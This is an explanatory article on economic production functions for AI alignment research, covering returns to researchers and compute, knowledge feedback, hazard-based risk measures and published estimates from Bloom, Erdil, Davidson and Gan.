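# Production functions for alignment progress: researcher labor, compute, serial time and diminishing returns

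## How models turn research into lower risk

AI alignment research aims to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. A production function for alignment progress is a rule that gives the speed of this research based on its inputs (researchers, computing power or "compute", and access to advanced models) and what researchers already know. Economists first wrote such rules for factories and then, from the 1960s on, for ideas in general. Models of AI risk use the same kind of rule, along with a second one that converts research progress into a lower chance of catastrophe, such as an irreversible loss of human control over AI.

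Both rules matter most when someone wants to know what extra time is worth. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher and co-author of the scenario *AI 2027*, said in Axios' *First look* (2026) that delaying superintelligence would give society more time to prepare and to solve the problems it brings. It is harder to say how much the extra time would reduce the risk. Suppose two people agree that dangerously capable AI will arrive in five years, and both put the chance of catastrophe at 50 percent if it does. One thinks each further year of alignment research would remove 20 percent of the remaining danger (measured as cumulative hazard, defined below), and the other thinks 4 percent. If the arrival slips by five years, the first person expects the probability of catastrophe to fall by 30 percentage points, to about 20 percent, while the second expects it to fall by only 7, to about 43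 percent.

The results of published models also depend on the rate of safety progress. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Li Gan (2026) studies rules that would slow down a frontier AI company, and finds that a promised limit on danger and a promised limit on delay both depend on the productivity of safety research, which nobody has measured in units of hazard. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom (2026) treats the initial risk and the yearly rate of safety progress as separate inputs, and looks for the launch date that gives people now alive the longest expected lives. The best wait is longest when safety progress is neither very fast nor very slow. If progress is very fast, a short wait is enough. If it is very slow, waiting achieves little while people go on dying of other causes, so an early launch is better unless the starting risk is extreme. Bostrom's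 best launch date depends on much besides alignment, but his model shows that the starting risk alone doesn't determine how long a delay is worthwhile.

### The four parts of a model

A model that quantifies the effect of a delay needs four parts. The first is a path of inputs, which gives the number of researchers and the amount of compute they have at each date. The second is a production function, which turns those inputs into a growing stock of alignment knowledge, R, made up of accumulated results, methods and tools. The third is the arrival date, T, when AI becomes capable enough that alignment must already work. The fourth is a success curve, which turns the value of R at T into a probability of avoiding catastrophe.

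If s(R) is the success curve, the probability of avoiding catastrophe is s(R(T)). Moving the arrival date back by a short interval raises this probability at the rate

s′(R) × dR/dt,

with both terms taken at the arrival date. The term dR/dt is the speed of research at that point, and s′(R) is the slope of the success curve, the safety gained per unit of new knowledge. A delay is therefore worth little if research has stalled by then, and equally little if research is moving fast along a flat stretch of the curve. Two people can disagree about either factor. Where waiting is itself dangerous, because risky systems are already in use, the modeler has to subtract the danger that accrues in the meantime.

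The production function takes the arrival date and the growth of the research workforce as given. Chip supply, investment and policy largely determine the date, and funding and hiring determine the workforce's growth. The function describes what research can produce with the time and people available.

### The standard equation

Most such models start from an equation in the economics of ideas:

dR/dt = A · L^λ · R^φ

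- dR/dt is the rate of progress, the knowledge added per unit of time.
- A is a constant for the general productivity of research. It also fixes the units.
- L is the number of researchers at work.
- λ, the parallel exponent, sets how the rate responds to more people working at once. At λ = 1, doubling the staff doubles the rate. At λ = 0.5 it raises the rate by 41 percent, since 2^0.5 ≈ 1.41.
- φ, the knowledge feedback, sets how existing knowledge affects the rate of further progress. It is positive if earlier results help and negative if the easy results run out.

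The equation generalizes one in economist Paul Romer's *Endogenous Technological Change* (1990), in which the output of new designs is proportional both to the skilled labor in research and to the stock of existing designs (λ = 1 and φ = 1). Romer chose proportionality largely for analytical convenience. He saw no sign in recent history that research opportunities were shrinking, and left the question to evidence.

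With φ = 1, the growth rate of knowledge is proportional to the number of researchers, so a growing research workforce should make economic growth accelerate. *R & D-Based Models of Economic Growth* (Charles Jones, 1995) showed that the record of the industrialized economies does not fit this prediction, and proposed a modified model. As *Growth* (Jones, 1998) restates it, the modification lets φ take any value below 1. *Growth and Ideas* (Jones, 2004), a handbook chapter, presents the general form with both exponents and gives the usual reasons for them. Researchers who work at the same time may duplicate one another's results, which suggests a λ below 1. φ combines two opposing effects. Past discoveries make today's researchers more productive, but they may also make new ideas harder to find, just as each catch from a pond stocked with 100 fish makes the next one harder.

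For φ other than 1, the equation has an exact solution:

R(T)^(1−φ) = R(0)^(1−φ) + (1−φ) · A · ∫ L^λ dt,

with the integral running from today to the arrival date. The whole history of the workforce enters through that integral, and φ then decides how much knowledge a given amount of effort leaves behind. Take a field with a starting stock of 1, a constant staff and a current rate of progress of 0.2 a year. If φ = 0, the stock reaches 2 after five years and 3 after ten, so the second five years add as much as the first. If φ = −1, the stock goes to 1.73 and then 2.24, and the second five years add only 0.5. If φ = 1, growth is exponential and the stock goes to 2.72 and then 7.39, a gain of 4.7 in the second five years. An observer who measured only today's rate of progress could not tell these fields apart, though the later five years are worth nine times as much knowledge in the last as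 in the slowest. Estimates of both exponents exist for other fields of research, and they vary widely.

### Combining people and compute

The equation can take inputs other than labor. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) models progress in AI algorithms with a version whose only input is the compute spent on experiments, on the assumption that compute limits progress more than labor does. A model with both inputs needs a rule for combining them into a single quantity of research effort, X, which replaces L.

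The simplest rule in common use is the Cobb-Douglas function, which multiplies the inputs after raising each to a fixed power:

X = K^α · L^(1−α),

where K is compute. Douglas and Verstyuk (2025), in *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants*, apply this form to the history of AI and set α at about 0.20. They did not fit that number to AI's progress. They inferred it from the share of output that American research organizations spend on payroll, using the textbook result that, in a competitive market, each input's share of income equals its exponent. At α = 0.20, doubling compute with the same staff raises output by 15 percent, and doubling the staff with the same compute raises it by 74 percent. Compute can always make up for missing people, at a price: a lab that lost half its researchers would need 16 times the compute to keep its pace. The figure describes AI research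 in general, measured by papers, patents and benchmark scores, and alignment research may use compute quite differently.

Unlimited replacement of one input by another is a strong assumption. The constant-elasticity-of-substitution function, or CES, relaxes it:

X = [½ K^θ + ½ L^θ]^(1/θ),

here with equal weights on the two inputs. The parameter θ fixes the elasticity of substitution, which equals 1/(1−θ) and measures how easily one input can replace the other. Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (a different economist from Charles Jones), uses a function of this family to combine the many tasks that make up a research project, and points out that particular values of θ give familiar averages. Suppose compute and labor both start at 1, and compute then rises tenfold while the staff stays the same:

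| θ | Elasticity of substitution | Type of average | Effort after tenfold compute | Limit as compute grows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | infinite | arithmetic mean | 5.5 | none |
| 0 | 1 | geometric mean (Cobb-Douglas) | 3.2 | none |
| −1 | 0.5 | harmonic mean | 1.8 | 2 |
| −∞ | 0 | the smaller input | 1 | 1 |

When θ is negative, increasing only one input raises output up to a ceiling, because the other input becomes a bottleneck. The ceiling is hard to detect from small increases. Doubling compute multiplies output by 1.41 under Cobb-Douglas and by 1.33 under the harmonic mean, a difference that noise in the data could hide. A thousandfold increase in compute multiplies output by about 32 under Cobb-Douglas and by just under 2 under the harmonic mean.

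Cobb-Douglas and CES describe how inputs combine at one moment. They don't replace the standard equation, whose R^φ term describes how past research affects later research.

### Hazard, probability and protection

On the risk side, many models work with hazards. A hazard is the chance per unit of time that a catastrophe happens, given that it has not happened yet. Adding up the hazard over a period gives the cumulative hazard H. The chance of getting through the period is e^(−H), so the probability of catastrophe is

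P = 1 − e^(−H).

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan 2026) gives the example of a hazard of 1 percent a month, which adds up to 0.12 over a year, or a probability of about 11 percent. A probability can also be converted into a total hazard, H. A 75 percent probability of catastrophe leaves a 25 percent chance of survival, so e^(−H) = 1/4 and H = ln 4, about 1.39. Hazards are convenient because, unlike probabilities, they add across months and sources of danger, and because halving a hazard means the same thing whatever its size.

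Gan separates two sources of risk. State hazard accrues for each month that a model of a given capability is in use. Step hazard accrues with each gain in capability, because nobody yet knows the properties of a newly trained, stronger model. If developers take longer to make the same gains, they add months of state hazard without changing the total step hazard. Any benefit from slowing down must therefore come from what researchers learn in the extra time.

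Protection, written S, is defined so that the hazard is e^(−S) times what it would be without any alignment knowledge. Adding ln 2, or 0.69, to S halves the hazard. Gan's papers omit the separate stock R and measure "safety knowledge" directly in units of S. The safety yield, σ, is the protection added per month at a stated level of effort. In Gan's calibration, a year of safety research at the usual effort adds 1.03 to S, which multiplies all later hazard by about 0.36. Gan chose this yield, rather than measuring it, to reproduce a judgment by the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, about how far a system of outside risk assessment would reduce the danger.

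### Three meanings of "diminishing returns"

People who say that alignment research has diminishing returns may mean any of three things, each with different consequences for the value of time.

Crowding means that adding more people at the same moment increases output less than proportionally, which corresponds to a λ below 1. For example, 100 researchers working for ten years and 400 working for two and a half years both put in 1,000 researcher-years. At λ = 0.5 and φ = 0, the smaller team produces twice as much knowledge because it duplicates less work. Crowding therefore makes a later arrival date more valuable relative to a larger staff, since hiring is a poor substitute for the lost years.

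If φ is negative, each result makes the next one harder to get, whether a small team found it slowly or a large team found it fast. Spreading the work over more years doesn't reverse this depletion, and years added at the end produce less than the years before them.

The remaining meaning of diminishing returns concerns risk, and would apply even if research never slowed. If the probability of catastrophe starts at 75 percent and research repeatedly halves the cumulative hazard at a steady pace, the probability falls to 50 percent, then 29, then 16. Each halving takes the same amount of research, but the reductions shrink from 25 percentage points to 21 and then 13. If the probability starts at 99.6 percent, the reductions grow at first. One halving lowers the probability only to 94 percent, and the next lowers it to 75.

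The line between depletion and this last kind depends partly on the unit of knowledge. Suppose every month of research adds the same protection, as in Gan's calibration at constant effort. Measured as S, knowledge grows linearly and φ is 0. But measured as R = e^S, which makes the hazard proportional to 1/R, it grows exponentially and φ is 1, as in Romer's model, even though the path of risk is the same. Modelers who measure knowledge as protection therefore can't directly use an estimate of φ based on patents, papers or crop yields. They first have to specify how much protection a patent's worth of knowledge provides.

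## Returns to adding researchers

Doubling a research field's staff seldom doubles its rate of progress. Some of the new people repeat what others are doing. For example, two groups that take up the same obvious problem in the same month may produce one result between them. Coordination also takes time, and the number of possible working pairs more than quadruples when a team doubles, from 45 among ten people to 190 among twenty.

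Newcomers also need mentors, who are scarce in a young field. Suppose 100 experienced researchers take on 100 beginners. Each beginner works at half speed during the first year and takes up a fifth of one mentor's time. If an experienced researcher working full time produces one unit a year, the mentors produce 80 units that year and the beginners 50. The total rises from 100 to 130, which corresponds to a λ of about 0.38. Most of that loss disappears once the beginners have learned the work, so λ may be lower for a sudden expansion than for a gradual one. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017) gives duplication and shortages of talent as other reasons to expect this difference.

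Researchers differ greatly in how much they contribute. If a field hires its best candidates first, each later hire adds less than the average. Bloom and colleagues allow for this by dividing research spending by the wage of skilled workers, so a less talented researcher on a lower salary counts as less than one person. In a field that was running out of talent, headcount would rise faster than this measure, so using headcount would give a lower estimate of λ from the same history.

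The best researcher in a larger pool also tends to be better, as *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) points out, so adding people helps even if only the top researchers matter. How much it helps depends on how unequal people are. If ability follows a bell curve, going from 300 researchers to 600 moves the expected best from about 2.9 to 3.1 standard deviations above the mean. If contributions follow a power law, in which the share of people who contribute more than x falls as 1/x², the expected largest contribution grows with the square root of the pool's size. A field that depended entirely on its best member would then have a λ of 0.5.

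The parallel exponent, λ, combines all these effects, and economists haven't agreed on its value. Bloom and colleagues assume λ = 1 in their main results and test 0.75 as an alternative. They note that the economist Michael Kremer has considered values above 1, because researchers in a larger network may make one another more productive. A constant λ also assumes that every doubling of researchers raises the rate of progress by the same percentage, however large the field is. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), which estimates how fast technology might advance with AI labor, uses λ = 0.75 but also tries a rule in which the growth rate of technology rises with the logarithm of the number of researchers. If researchers are counted individually, that rule makes growth 30 percent faster when a field goes from 10 people to 20, but only 12 percent faster when it goes from 300 to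 600.

### Exchanging people for years

In the exact solution of the standard equation, the workforce affects knowledge at arrival only through the integral of L^λ over time, which one can call effective effort. With a constant staff, effective effort is L^λ multiplied by the number of years, T. Doubling the staff multiplies it by 2^λ, and so does multiplying the years by 2^λ. Doubling a staff for ten years is therefore worth

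10 × (2^λ − 1)

extra years at the original size.

| λ | Rate of progress after doubling the staff | Extra years equal to doubling the staff for ten years | Staff needed to do ten years' work in five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 times | 10 | 2 times |
| 0.75 | 1.68 times | 6.8 | 2.5 times |
| 0.5 | 1.41 times | 4.1 | 4 times |
| 0.25 | 1.19 times | 1.9 | 16 times |

At φ = 0, knowledge gained is proportional to effective effort, so the figures apply directly to knowledge. The exchange rate between people and years is the same for other values of φ, because the stock of knowledge depends on total effort, whichever of the two it came from.

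The last column is the most relevant if AI arrives early. If it arrives in five years instead of ten, a field with λ = 1 can make up for the lost time by doubling its staff from the start. With λ = 0.25, the field would need sixteen times as many people, and few fields could find, train and manage that many in time.

A low λ doesn't raise the value of every delay, however. A delay adds years at the end, when a growing field has the most researchers, and crowding reduces the advantage of that size. If the workforce grows by 20 percent a year, the tenth year supplies 20 percent of the decade's effective effort at λ = 1, about 15 percent at λ = 0.5 and 12 percent at λ = 0.25. In a field of constant size, it supplies 10 percent.

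### What φ implies for the last year

With a constant staff, A · L^λ is a constant, c, and the exact solution for a starting stock of 1 simplifies to

R(t) = [1 + (1−φ) · c · t]^(1/(1−φ))

for any φ except 1, where the solution is R(t) = e^(ct).

At φ = 0 the stock grows linearly with time. When φ is between 0 and 1, growth accelerates, and the stock eventually grows as a power of time with an exponent above 1, such as the square of time at φ = 0.5. When φ is negative, the stock keeps growing but more and more slowly, and at φ = −1 it eventually grows as the square root of time. When φ is above 1, the stock becomes infinite after a finite number of years, so the equation must stop describing any real field before then.

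The table extends the earlier example, in which each field starts with a stock of 1 and a rate of progress of 0.2 a year. The lowest value of φ comes from an estimate for the American economy, discussed below.

| φ | Long-run growth with time | Added in the first year | Added in the tenth year | Stock after ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2.4 | t^0.29 | 0.16 | 0.05 | 1.83 |
| −1 | t^0.5 | 0.18 | 0.09 | 2.24 |
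| 0 | t | 0.20 | 0.20 | 3.00 |
| 0.5 | t² | 0.21 | 0.39 | 4.00 |
| 1 | exponential | 0.22 | 1.34 | 7.39 |

The gains in the first year are nearly equal, but the largest gain in the tenth year is more than 25 times the smallest. An estimate of the value of the last year before arrival that uses today's rate of progress is correct only if φ is zero. It is too low if φ is positive, because the last year builds on everything learned before it, and too high if φ is negative, because the easiest results have already been found.

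Many economists write β for 1 − φ, so that a larger β means faster depletion. Once the stock of knowledge is much larger than it was at the start, 1 percent more time gives about 1/β percent more knowledge, and a staff 1 percent larger throughout gives about λ/β percent more. The ratio λ/β is called the returns to research effort, or r. If the staff grows at a steady rate g, knowledge eventually grows at the rate r · g. Most published estimates are of r.

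### Whether alignment researchers "stack"

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, argues that alignment needs many years of calendar time because its researchers do not "stack". Researchers stack if quadrupling a highly skilled team lets it finish in about a quarter of the time, which corresponds to λ = 1.

Soares bases the argument partly on the observation that people who can lead research strike out in a new direction when they enter the field instead of joining an existing one. Soares sees no synergy between the programs of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, two of the field's best-known theorists, and thinks that later arrivals such as John Wentworth did little to speed up either. Soares also tried several ways to get leaders to pursue one direction together, but none worked. The argument also assumes that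 a leader who finds a few like-minded colleagues and good operational help might go about twice as fast.

Soares attributes the pattern to the breadth of the problem. There are very many possible approaches, few people have an intuition that can guide them toward a plausible one, and those intuitions point in different directions. Adding leaders therefore adds directions but does little to speed up any of them. In a deliberately crude version of the argument, every direction takes 30 years of study to succeed, so recruiting more people could not produce a solution sooner than 30 years after the first leader began. Soares grants that real directions differ in length, so new people shorten the expected wait at least a little. Soares also considers the pattern a healthy and common way for a field to begin.

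Several critics reject the fixed 30 years. If each direction instead has a constant chance of success per year, takes 30 years on average, and is independent of the others, n directions produce the first success after an average of 30/n years. This is the same result as if all n leaders had combined their efforts perfectly, so the field behaves as though λ were 1 even though the leaders don't help each other. Adding directions helps less if each has a minimum duration. If every direction needs at least 10 years, plus a random period that averages 20, the expected wait is 30 years with one direction, 15 with four and 11 with twenty. The disagreement is thus largely about how much of each direction's duration is fixed and how much is random.

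Another reply assumes that most directions lead nowhere and that researchers can only find out which ones by trying them. If each has a 5 percent chance of working, ten independent directions give a 40 percent chance that at least one works, twenty give 64 percent and forty give 87 percent. Here too the benefit depends on independence, because directions that rest on the same mistaken assumption will fail together, and adding more of them achieves little.

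Critics also dispute how separate the programs are, pointing out that even a failed program gives the next researcher a better idea of where to look. Because this benefit passes from past work to later work, it raises φ more than λ. Soares suggests, less hopefully, that some workable approaches may be visible only to people who grew up with the partial successes and failures of earlier ones. In that case the field needs successive generations as well as many people. Other critics attribute the lack of cooperation to incentives and management. Academic researchers usually have to build on earlier work to publish, whereas alignment researchers have been freer to start afresh, and someone who is good at theory may be poor at coordinating a team.

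Soares's evidence comes from a handful of theorists and from personal attempts to bring leaders together. It supports a low λ for people who originate research programs, but is much weaker evidence about people who run experiments on existing models, whose work divides more easily. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* predicts that more researchers would reduce the danger faster because they can work on subproblems in parallel. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*, written when the field was much smaller, put the number of alignment researchers at about 300, against perhaps 100,000 people working on machine learning capabilities. It also said that many of the 300 were doing theory with little connection to actual models, and that OpenAI's scalable alignment team had only about seven members. If that diagnosis was right, researchers' efforts failed to add up partly because of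 the kind of work they had chosen, and a large experimental effort could have a higher λ.

### Falling research productivity

Bloom and colleagues provide the best-known measurements of how research output responds to the number of researchers. They define research productivity as the growth rate research produces divided by the effective number of researchers. If φ were 1, as in Romer's model, a fixed number of researchers would produce constant exponential growth, and this ratio would stay constant.

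In the American economy, research effort has risen by a factor of 23 since the 1930s. Growth in total factor productivity, the part of economic growth not due to added labor or capital, has slowed somewhat over the same period. Research productivity has therefore fallen by a factor of 41. At the average rate of decline, it halves every 13 years, so the country has to double its research effort that often to keep growth steady.

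Computer chips show a similar pattern. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years between 1971 and 2014, while the research effort behind that growth rose 18-fold. The size of the increase depends on whose research is counted. It is 8-fold on the narrowest industry-wide count and about 350-fold for Intel alone. Research productivity also fell for corn, soybeans and wheat, and in more than 85 percent of the firms in the sample. The journal version (Bloom et al., 2020) reaches the same overall conclusion.

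Depletion has to be measured by comparing the fall in research productivity with the progress made over the same period. Research productivity in chips fell by 6.8 percent a year, faster than in the economy at large, but chip density grew by 35 percent a year. Dividing the rate of decline by the rate of growth gives a β of about 0.2, or φ = 0.8, the mildest depletion among the cases in which productivity fell. For the whole economy, β is 3.4 and φ is −2.4. The chip industry's productivity fell quickly because its research effort grew quickly and pushed the technology a long way forward. Similarly, if alignment researchers now produce fewer important results per head than ten years ago, the field may be running out of ideas, or it may have advanced a long way.

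These values of β depend on the assumption that λ is 1. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, tried to estimate λ and β separately from the same American data but could not. The number of researchers and productivity both rose so steadily that their correlation is 0.974, and 67 years of data carry about as much information for this purpose as three independent observations. Their best fit puts λ at 1.33 and β at 5.42, with standard errors of roughly 0.8 and 2.5. The data can't rule out a λ of zero, which would mean that the measured number of researchers had no effect on productivity. Erdil and colleagues conclude that anyone who accepts a large effect must have other reasons for it.

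This is a serious gap for anyone who wants to know the value of time. Suppose a field has an r of 0.3, close to the American figure. If λ is 1, then 1/β is also 0.3, and 10 percent more time yields about 3 percent more knowledge in the long run. If λ is 0.25, then 1/β is 1.2, and the same extra time yields about 12 percent more. Both cases fit a history of steady growth in staff and output equally well, but extra time adds four times as much knowledge in the second.

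### Returns in AI software

Software offers a cleaner measure of output, which is how much less computation a new program needs to match an old one. Erdil and colleagues, then at the research group Epoch AI, studied the progress of Stockfish, an open-source chess program, between 2013 and 2024. They used as the input the number of tests that its developers' shared testing system completed each day, where each test compares versions of the program in games. Because this number did not rise in step with the program's efficiency, they could estimate the two exponents separately. They found a λ of 0.39 and a β of 0.48, each with a standard error below 0.1, which makes r about 0.83.

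The low λ is striking, because many contributors can share the work of testing changes to a chess program. Doubling the tests raised the rate of improvement by only 31 percent, so doubling them for ten years would have added about three years' worth of progress. But the number of tests reflects both computation and volunteers' ideas, and it may have responded to progress as well as caused it, since people put more effort into a project when it looks promising. Erdil and colleagues did not correct for that. They also show that the simpler method of dividing the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of testing can mislead badly, since it gives an r of 2.4, nearly three times their fitted value.

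For other kinds of software, they had only an average rate of improvement over several years, which they compared with the number of authors publishing on the subject. In computer vision, where efficiency doubled about every nine months between 2012 and 2022, they estimate an r of 1.4, with a 90 percent range from 0.8 to 2.4. The estimate is 1.1 for linear programming, a standard method of optimization (range 0.2 to 3.1), and 3.5 for programs that solve logical satisfiability problems. So little data barely constrains the individual exponents, and the range for λ in computer vision is 0.3 to 6.

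Later models of AI progress build on these figures. *GATE* (2025), a model of the economic effects of automation, takes an r of 1.25 from this work, assumes a λ of 0.4 and calculates β from the two, on the ground that only the ratio r has been estimated reliably. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), published by the research group Forethought, Davidson and Houlden use an r of 1.2 to study how fast AI software would improve if AI systems did the research. They define r as the number of times software doubles when cumulative research labor doubles.

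Davidson and Houlden start with the 1.4 for computer vision. They double it to 2.8 because more efficient training also produces more capable models, and raise it to 4 for improvements made after the main training run. They then lower it to 3 because their scenario holds the compute for experiments fixed, and to 1.7 because researchers would no longer have ever larger hardware to explore. Finally, they lower it to 1.2 to allow for returns that worsen as software nears its limits. They treat anything from 0.4 to 3.6 as plausible. Only the starting figure comes from comparing research input with research output, and much of the rest is judgment.

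They set λ to 0.6 but say they know of no good evidence for that value. They give labor an exponent of 0.5 within research effort, with compute making up the rest, so the number of researchers has a combined exponent of 0.3 (0.6 × 0.5). Thirty times as many researchers would make progress 2.8 times as fast. Making the existing researchers think thirty times faster would make it 5.5 times as fast, because faster thinking causes no crowding.

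| Source | Field | λ | φ | r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bloom and colleagues | US economy | 1 (assumed) | −2.4 | 0.3 |
| Bloom and colleagues | Corn yields | 1 (assumed) | −6.2 to −3.5 | 0.1 to 0.2 |
| Bloom and colleagues | Chip density | 1 (assumed) | 0.8 | 5 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Stockfish | 0.39 | 0.52 | 0.83 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer vision | 1.4 (0.3 to 6) | 0.02 | 1.4 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Linear programming | 1.3 (0.2 to 5.8) | −0.3 | 1.1 |
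| Davidson and Houlden | AI software | 0.6 (assumed) | 0.75 | 1.2 (labor only) |

### Applying these figures to alignment

Alignment is a kind of AI research, but the software estimates are hard to apply to it, mainly because its output is hard to measure. Engineers can state how much computation a better algorithm saves, but alignment researchers have no accepted unit for judging that a result is a 10 percent improvement. Bloom and colleagues had the same problem in medicine. They measured falling research productivity for cancer and heart disease but reported no β, because its value would have depended on the units they chose for health.

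The labor input is uncertain too. *PSA*, a post by two people who work on AI safety, argues that only a small part of the safety community works directly on aligning superintelligent systems, but concedes that the boundary is debatable. The choice of boundary can change an estimate of r severalfold. Erdil and colleagues warn that in new fields a narrow count of researchers often grows much faster than a broad one, because it starts from a lower base. If alignment knowledge grew steadily by 30 percent a year while the narrow count grew by 40 percent and the broad count by 10 percent, dividing output growth by input growth would give an r of 0.75 with the narrow count and 3 with the broad one.

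The fields with good estimates are also unusual. Bloom and colleagues considered many others but dropped those in which they could not match a measure of research to a measure of results. The remaining fields are mostly technologies with one clear goal and decades of steady improvement. In AI software, experimental compute grew along with the number of researchers, so estimating r from author counts alone overstates researchers' contribution by including some of the progress that compute made possible. Alignment may also lose knowledge in a way that chip design does not, if AI developers change their methods and earlier results stop applying. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* predicts that this problem will shrink as superintelligence approaches, because researchers will be more confident that the first superintelligent systems will use the techniques they study. That would make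 late research more valuable than its volume suggests.

There appear to be no direct estimates of λ or φ for alignment, whether from papers, citations or benchmark gains per researcher. Paper counts would be a poor basis for an estimate, because a larger staff writes more papers even if its members duplicate one another's findings. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) comes closest to measuring benchmark gains. It compares AI systems with 28 human researchers at correcting known faults in models. Each researcher had at least a year of technical experience in AI safety and had written a paper on the relevant fault. The study covers ten faults that benchmarks or automated audits can score, and according to the paper, the results may not extend to open-ended research that is hard to supervise. The study measures human performance but does not compare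 teams of different sizes, so it does not show how performance changes as researchers are added.

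## Compute as a research input

Experiments on AI models require compute as well as labor, and the amount of compute depends on the kind of work. Training experiments need the most. To find out whether a new training method makes a model more honest, a team has to train at least two versions, one with the method and one without, and usually several more to rule out chance. Testing can also take a lot of compute. A lab looking for behavior that occurs once in 100,000 tasks has to run about 300,000 tasks for a 95 percent chance of seeing it at least once. Interpretability, the attempt to understand what happens inside a model, takes little compute on a small model, but on a large one it can require recording the model's internal activity over huge amounts of text and training a second network to find patterns in the recordings.

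Theory and conceptual work need almost no compute. Someone proving a theorem about rational agents, or working out how a training method could fail, mainly needs time. Many experiments need a moderate amount of compute, because researchers can run them on small, freely available models.

*How to pace the US frontier* (AI Futures Project, 2026), a set of proposals for regulating AI companies, distinguishes safety work that uses large amounts of compute in advance, to solve a scientific problem, from work that uses it while a system is running, for instance to monitor it better. Only compute used in advance clearly adds to the stock of alignment knowledge. Monitoring lowers the risk while it runs, but most of that protection disappears when the lab switches it off.

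### Gan's learning multiplier

Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, uses a simple rule for how compute affects the speed of safety research:

y(s) = ψ + (1 − ψ) · (s/s₀)^α

- s is the share of the lab's compute that goes to safety research, and s₀ is the usual share, 5 percent.
- y(s), the learning multiplier, is the speed of learning relative to its speed at the usual share. It multiplies the safety yield, σ.
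- ψ is the part of ordinary learning that needs no dedicated compute, such as what a lab learns from studying the models its customers use.
- α sets how strongly the rest of learning responds to compute.

Gan sets both ψ and α to 0.5. With these values, half of learning continues even without safety compute, and the other half grows with the square root of safety's share of compute.

| Share of compute for safety | Learning multiplier | Months needed for a usual year's learning |
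|---|---|---|
| 0 percent | 0.50 | 24 |
| 5 percent | 1.00 | 12 |
| 10 percent | 1.21 | 9.9 |
| 25 percent | 1.62 | 7.4 |
| 50 percent | 2.08 | 5.8 |
| 100 percent | 2.74 | 4.4 |

If a lab gave all its compute to safety, safety's share would rise twentyfold. The half of learning that uses compute would go 4.47 times as fast (the square root of 20), but the other half would not speed up, so learning as a whole would go only 2.74 times as fast. Under this rule, compute is a weak substitute for time, and a lab that has lost more than about 60 percent of its research period can't make up the loss even with all its compute.

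That conclusion depends on two numbers that Gan assumed. Gan lists both as illustrative, and the calibration of the model could not have revealed them. The fit of the safety yield assumes that safety research keeps its usual share. At that share, y equals 1 whatever ψ and α are, so any other pair of values would have fitted equally well. Other values lead to very different limits on what compute can do:

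| Learning multiplier with all compute in safety | α = 0.2 | α = 0.5 | α = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ψ = 0 | 1.8 | 4.5 | 11.0 |
| ψ = 0.5 | 1.4 | 2.7 | 6.0 |
| ψ = 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.3 | 2.0 |

The values also affect where a lab should get extra compute for safety. Gan compares taking it from customers, who lose services, with taking it from capability research, which delays stronger models. The better source removes more hazard for each unit of service that customers lose. In the baseline, with a modest limit on lost services, capability research is the better source only if customers could use less than 63.5 percent of the lab's compute once capability research is finished. If ψ is 0.9, capability research is better however much compute customers could use. Extra compute then adds little to safety knowledge, while a delay gives all of the learning more time, including the part that needs no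 compute.

The rule leaves out researchers. It assumes that the existing staff could use twenty times as much compute, with no loss beyond the diminishing returns from the square root.

### Share or amount

In Gan's baseline, learning depends on the share of compute that goes to safety, not the amount. Share and amount are proportional when total compute is constant, but Gan assumes that the lab's compute doubles every six months, so it grows eightfold over the model's 18 months. A safety team with a constant 5 percent share would learn no faster at the end than at the start, despite having eight times as much compute.

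If the amount matters instead, the rule becomes

y = ψ + (1 − ψ) · (s/s₀)^α · (K/K₀)^α,

where K/K₀ is the growth of the lab's total compute since the start. With a constant share and α = 0.5, the half of learning that uses compute speeds up 2.8-fold over the 18 months, and learning as a whole speeds up 1.9-fold.

| Month | Total compute | Speed of learning if the share matters | Speed of learning if the amount matters |
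|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 6 | 2 | 1 | 1.21 |
| 12 | 4 | 1 | 1.50 |
| 18 | 8 | 1 | 1.91 |
| 30 | 32 | 1 | 3.33 |

Over the first 18 months, the lab learns as much as it would have in about 25 months at its initial speed. The difference is much larger for a year added at the end. If compute keeps growing, months 18 to 30 bring as much learning as 30 months at the initial speed, compared with 12 under the share rule. Using the amount of compute rather than the share therefore multiplies the knowledge gained in the extra year by about 2.5, with the same staff, safety share, ψ and α.

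The reason for the delay also starts to matter. Suppose AI arrives when compute has grown eightfold, and a chip shortage stretches that growth from 18 months to 30. The extra year adds about 17 months' worth of learning at the initial speed, because the safety team has fewer chips at every date than it would have without the shortage. If regulators instead hold back capability research while chip supply keeps growing, the extra year adds 30 months' worth. Under the share rule, it adds 12 months' worth in both cases.

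Growth in compute causes this acceleration, and progress would stop accelerating if compute stopped growing. An observer could easily mistake the acceleration for positive knowledge feedback, because a φ above zero would speed up progress in the same way.

Gan also tries the version in which the amount matters. With the underlying dangers unchanged, this assumption lowers the probability of catastrophe at full speed from 75 to 59 percent. It also makes late delays more valuable. Gan shows this with a rule that lets labs use only older models for capability research, which slows a lab mostly toward the end of the period. Tuned to allow a year's delay, the rule lowers the probability of catastrophe by 7 percentage points if the share matters and by 36 if the amount does.

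The best time to use safety compute also depends on whether its share of the lab's compute or its absolute amount matters. When the share matters, growing compute is a reason to do safety research early, because 1 percent of the lab's chips can serve more customers each month but produces no more safety knowledge. Gan finds that this effect alone, after discounting, lowers the best ratio of safety compute to customer compute by about 10 percent a month. When the amount matters and α is 0.5, the effect of compute growth cancels out. In either case, early research has the advantage of protecting against more of the danger still to come.

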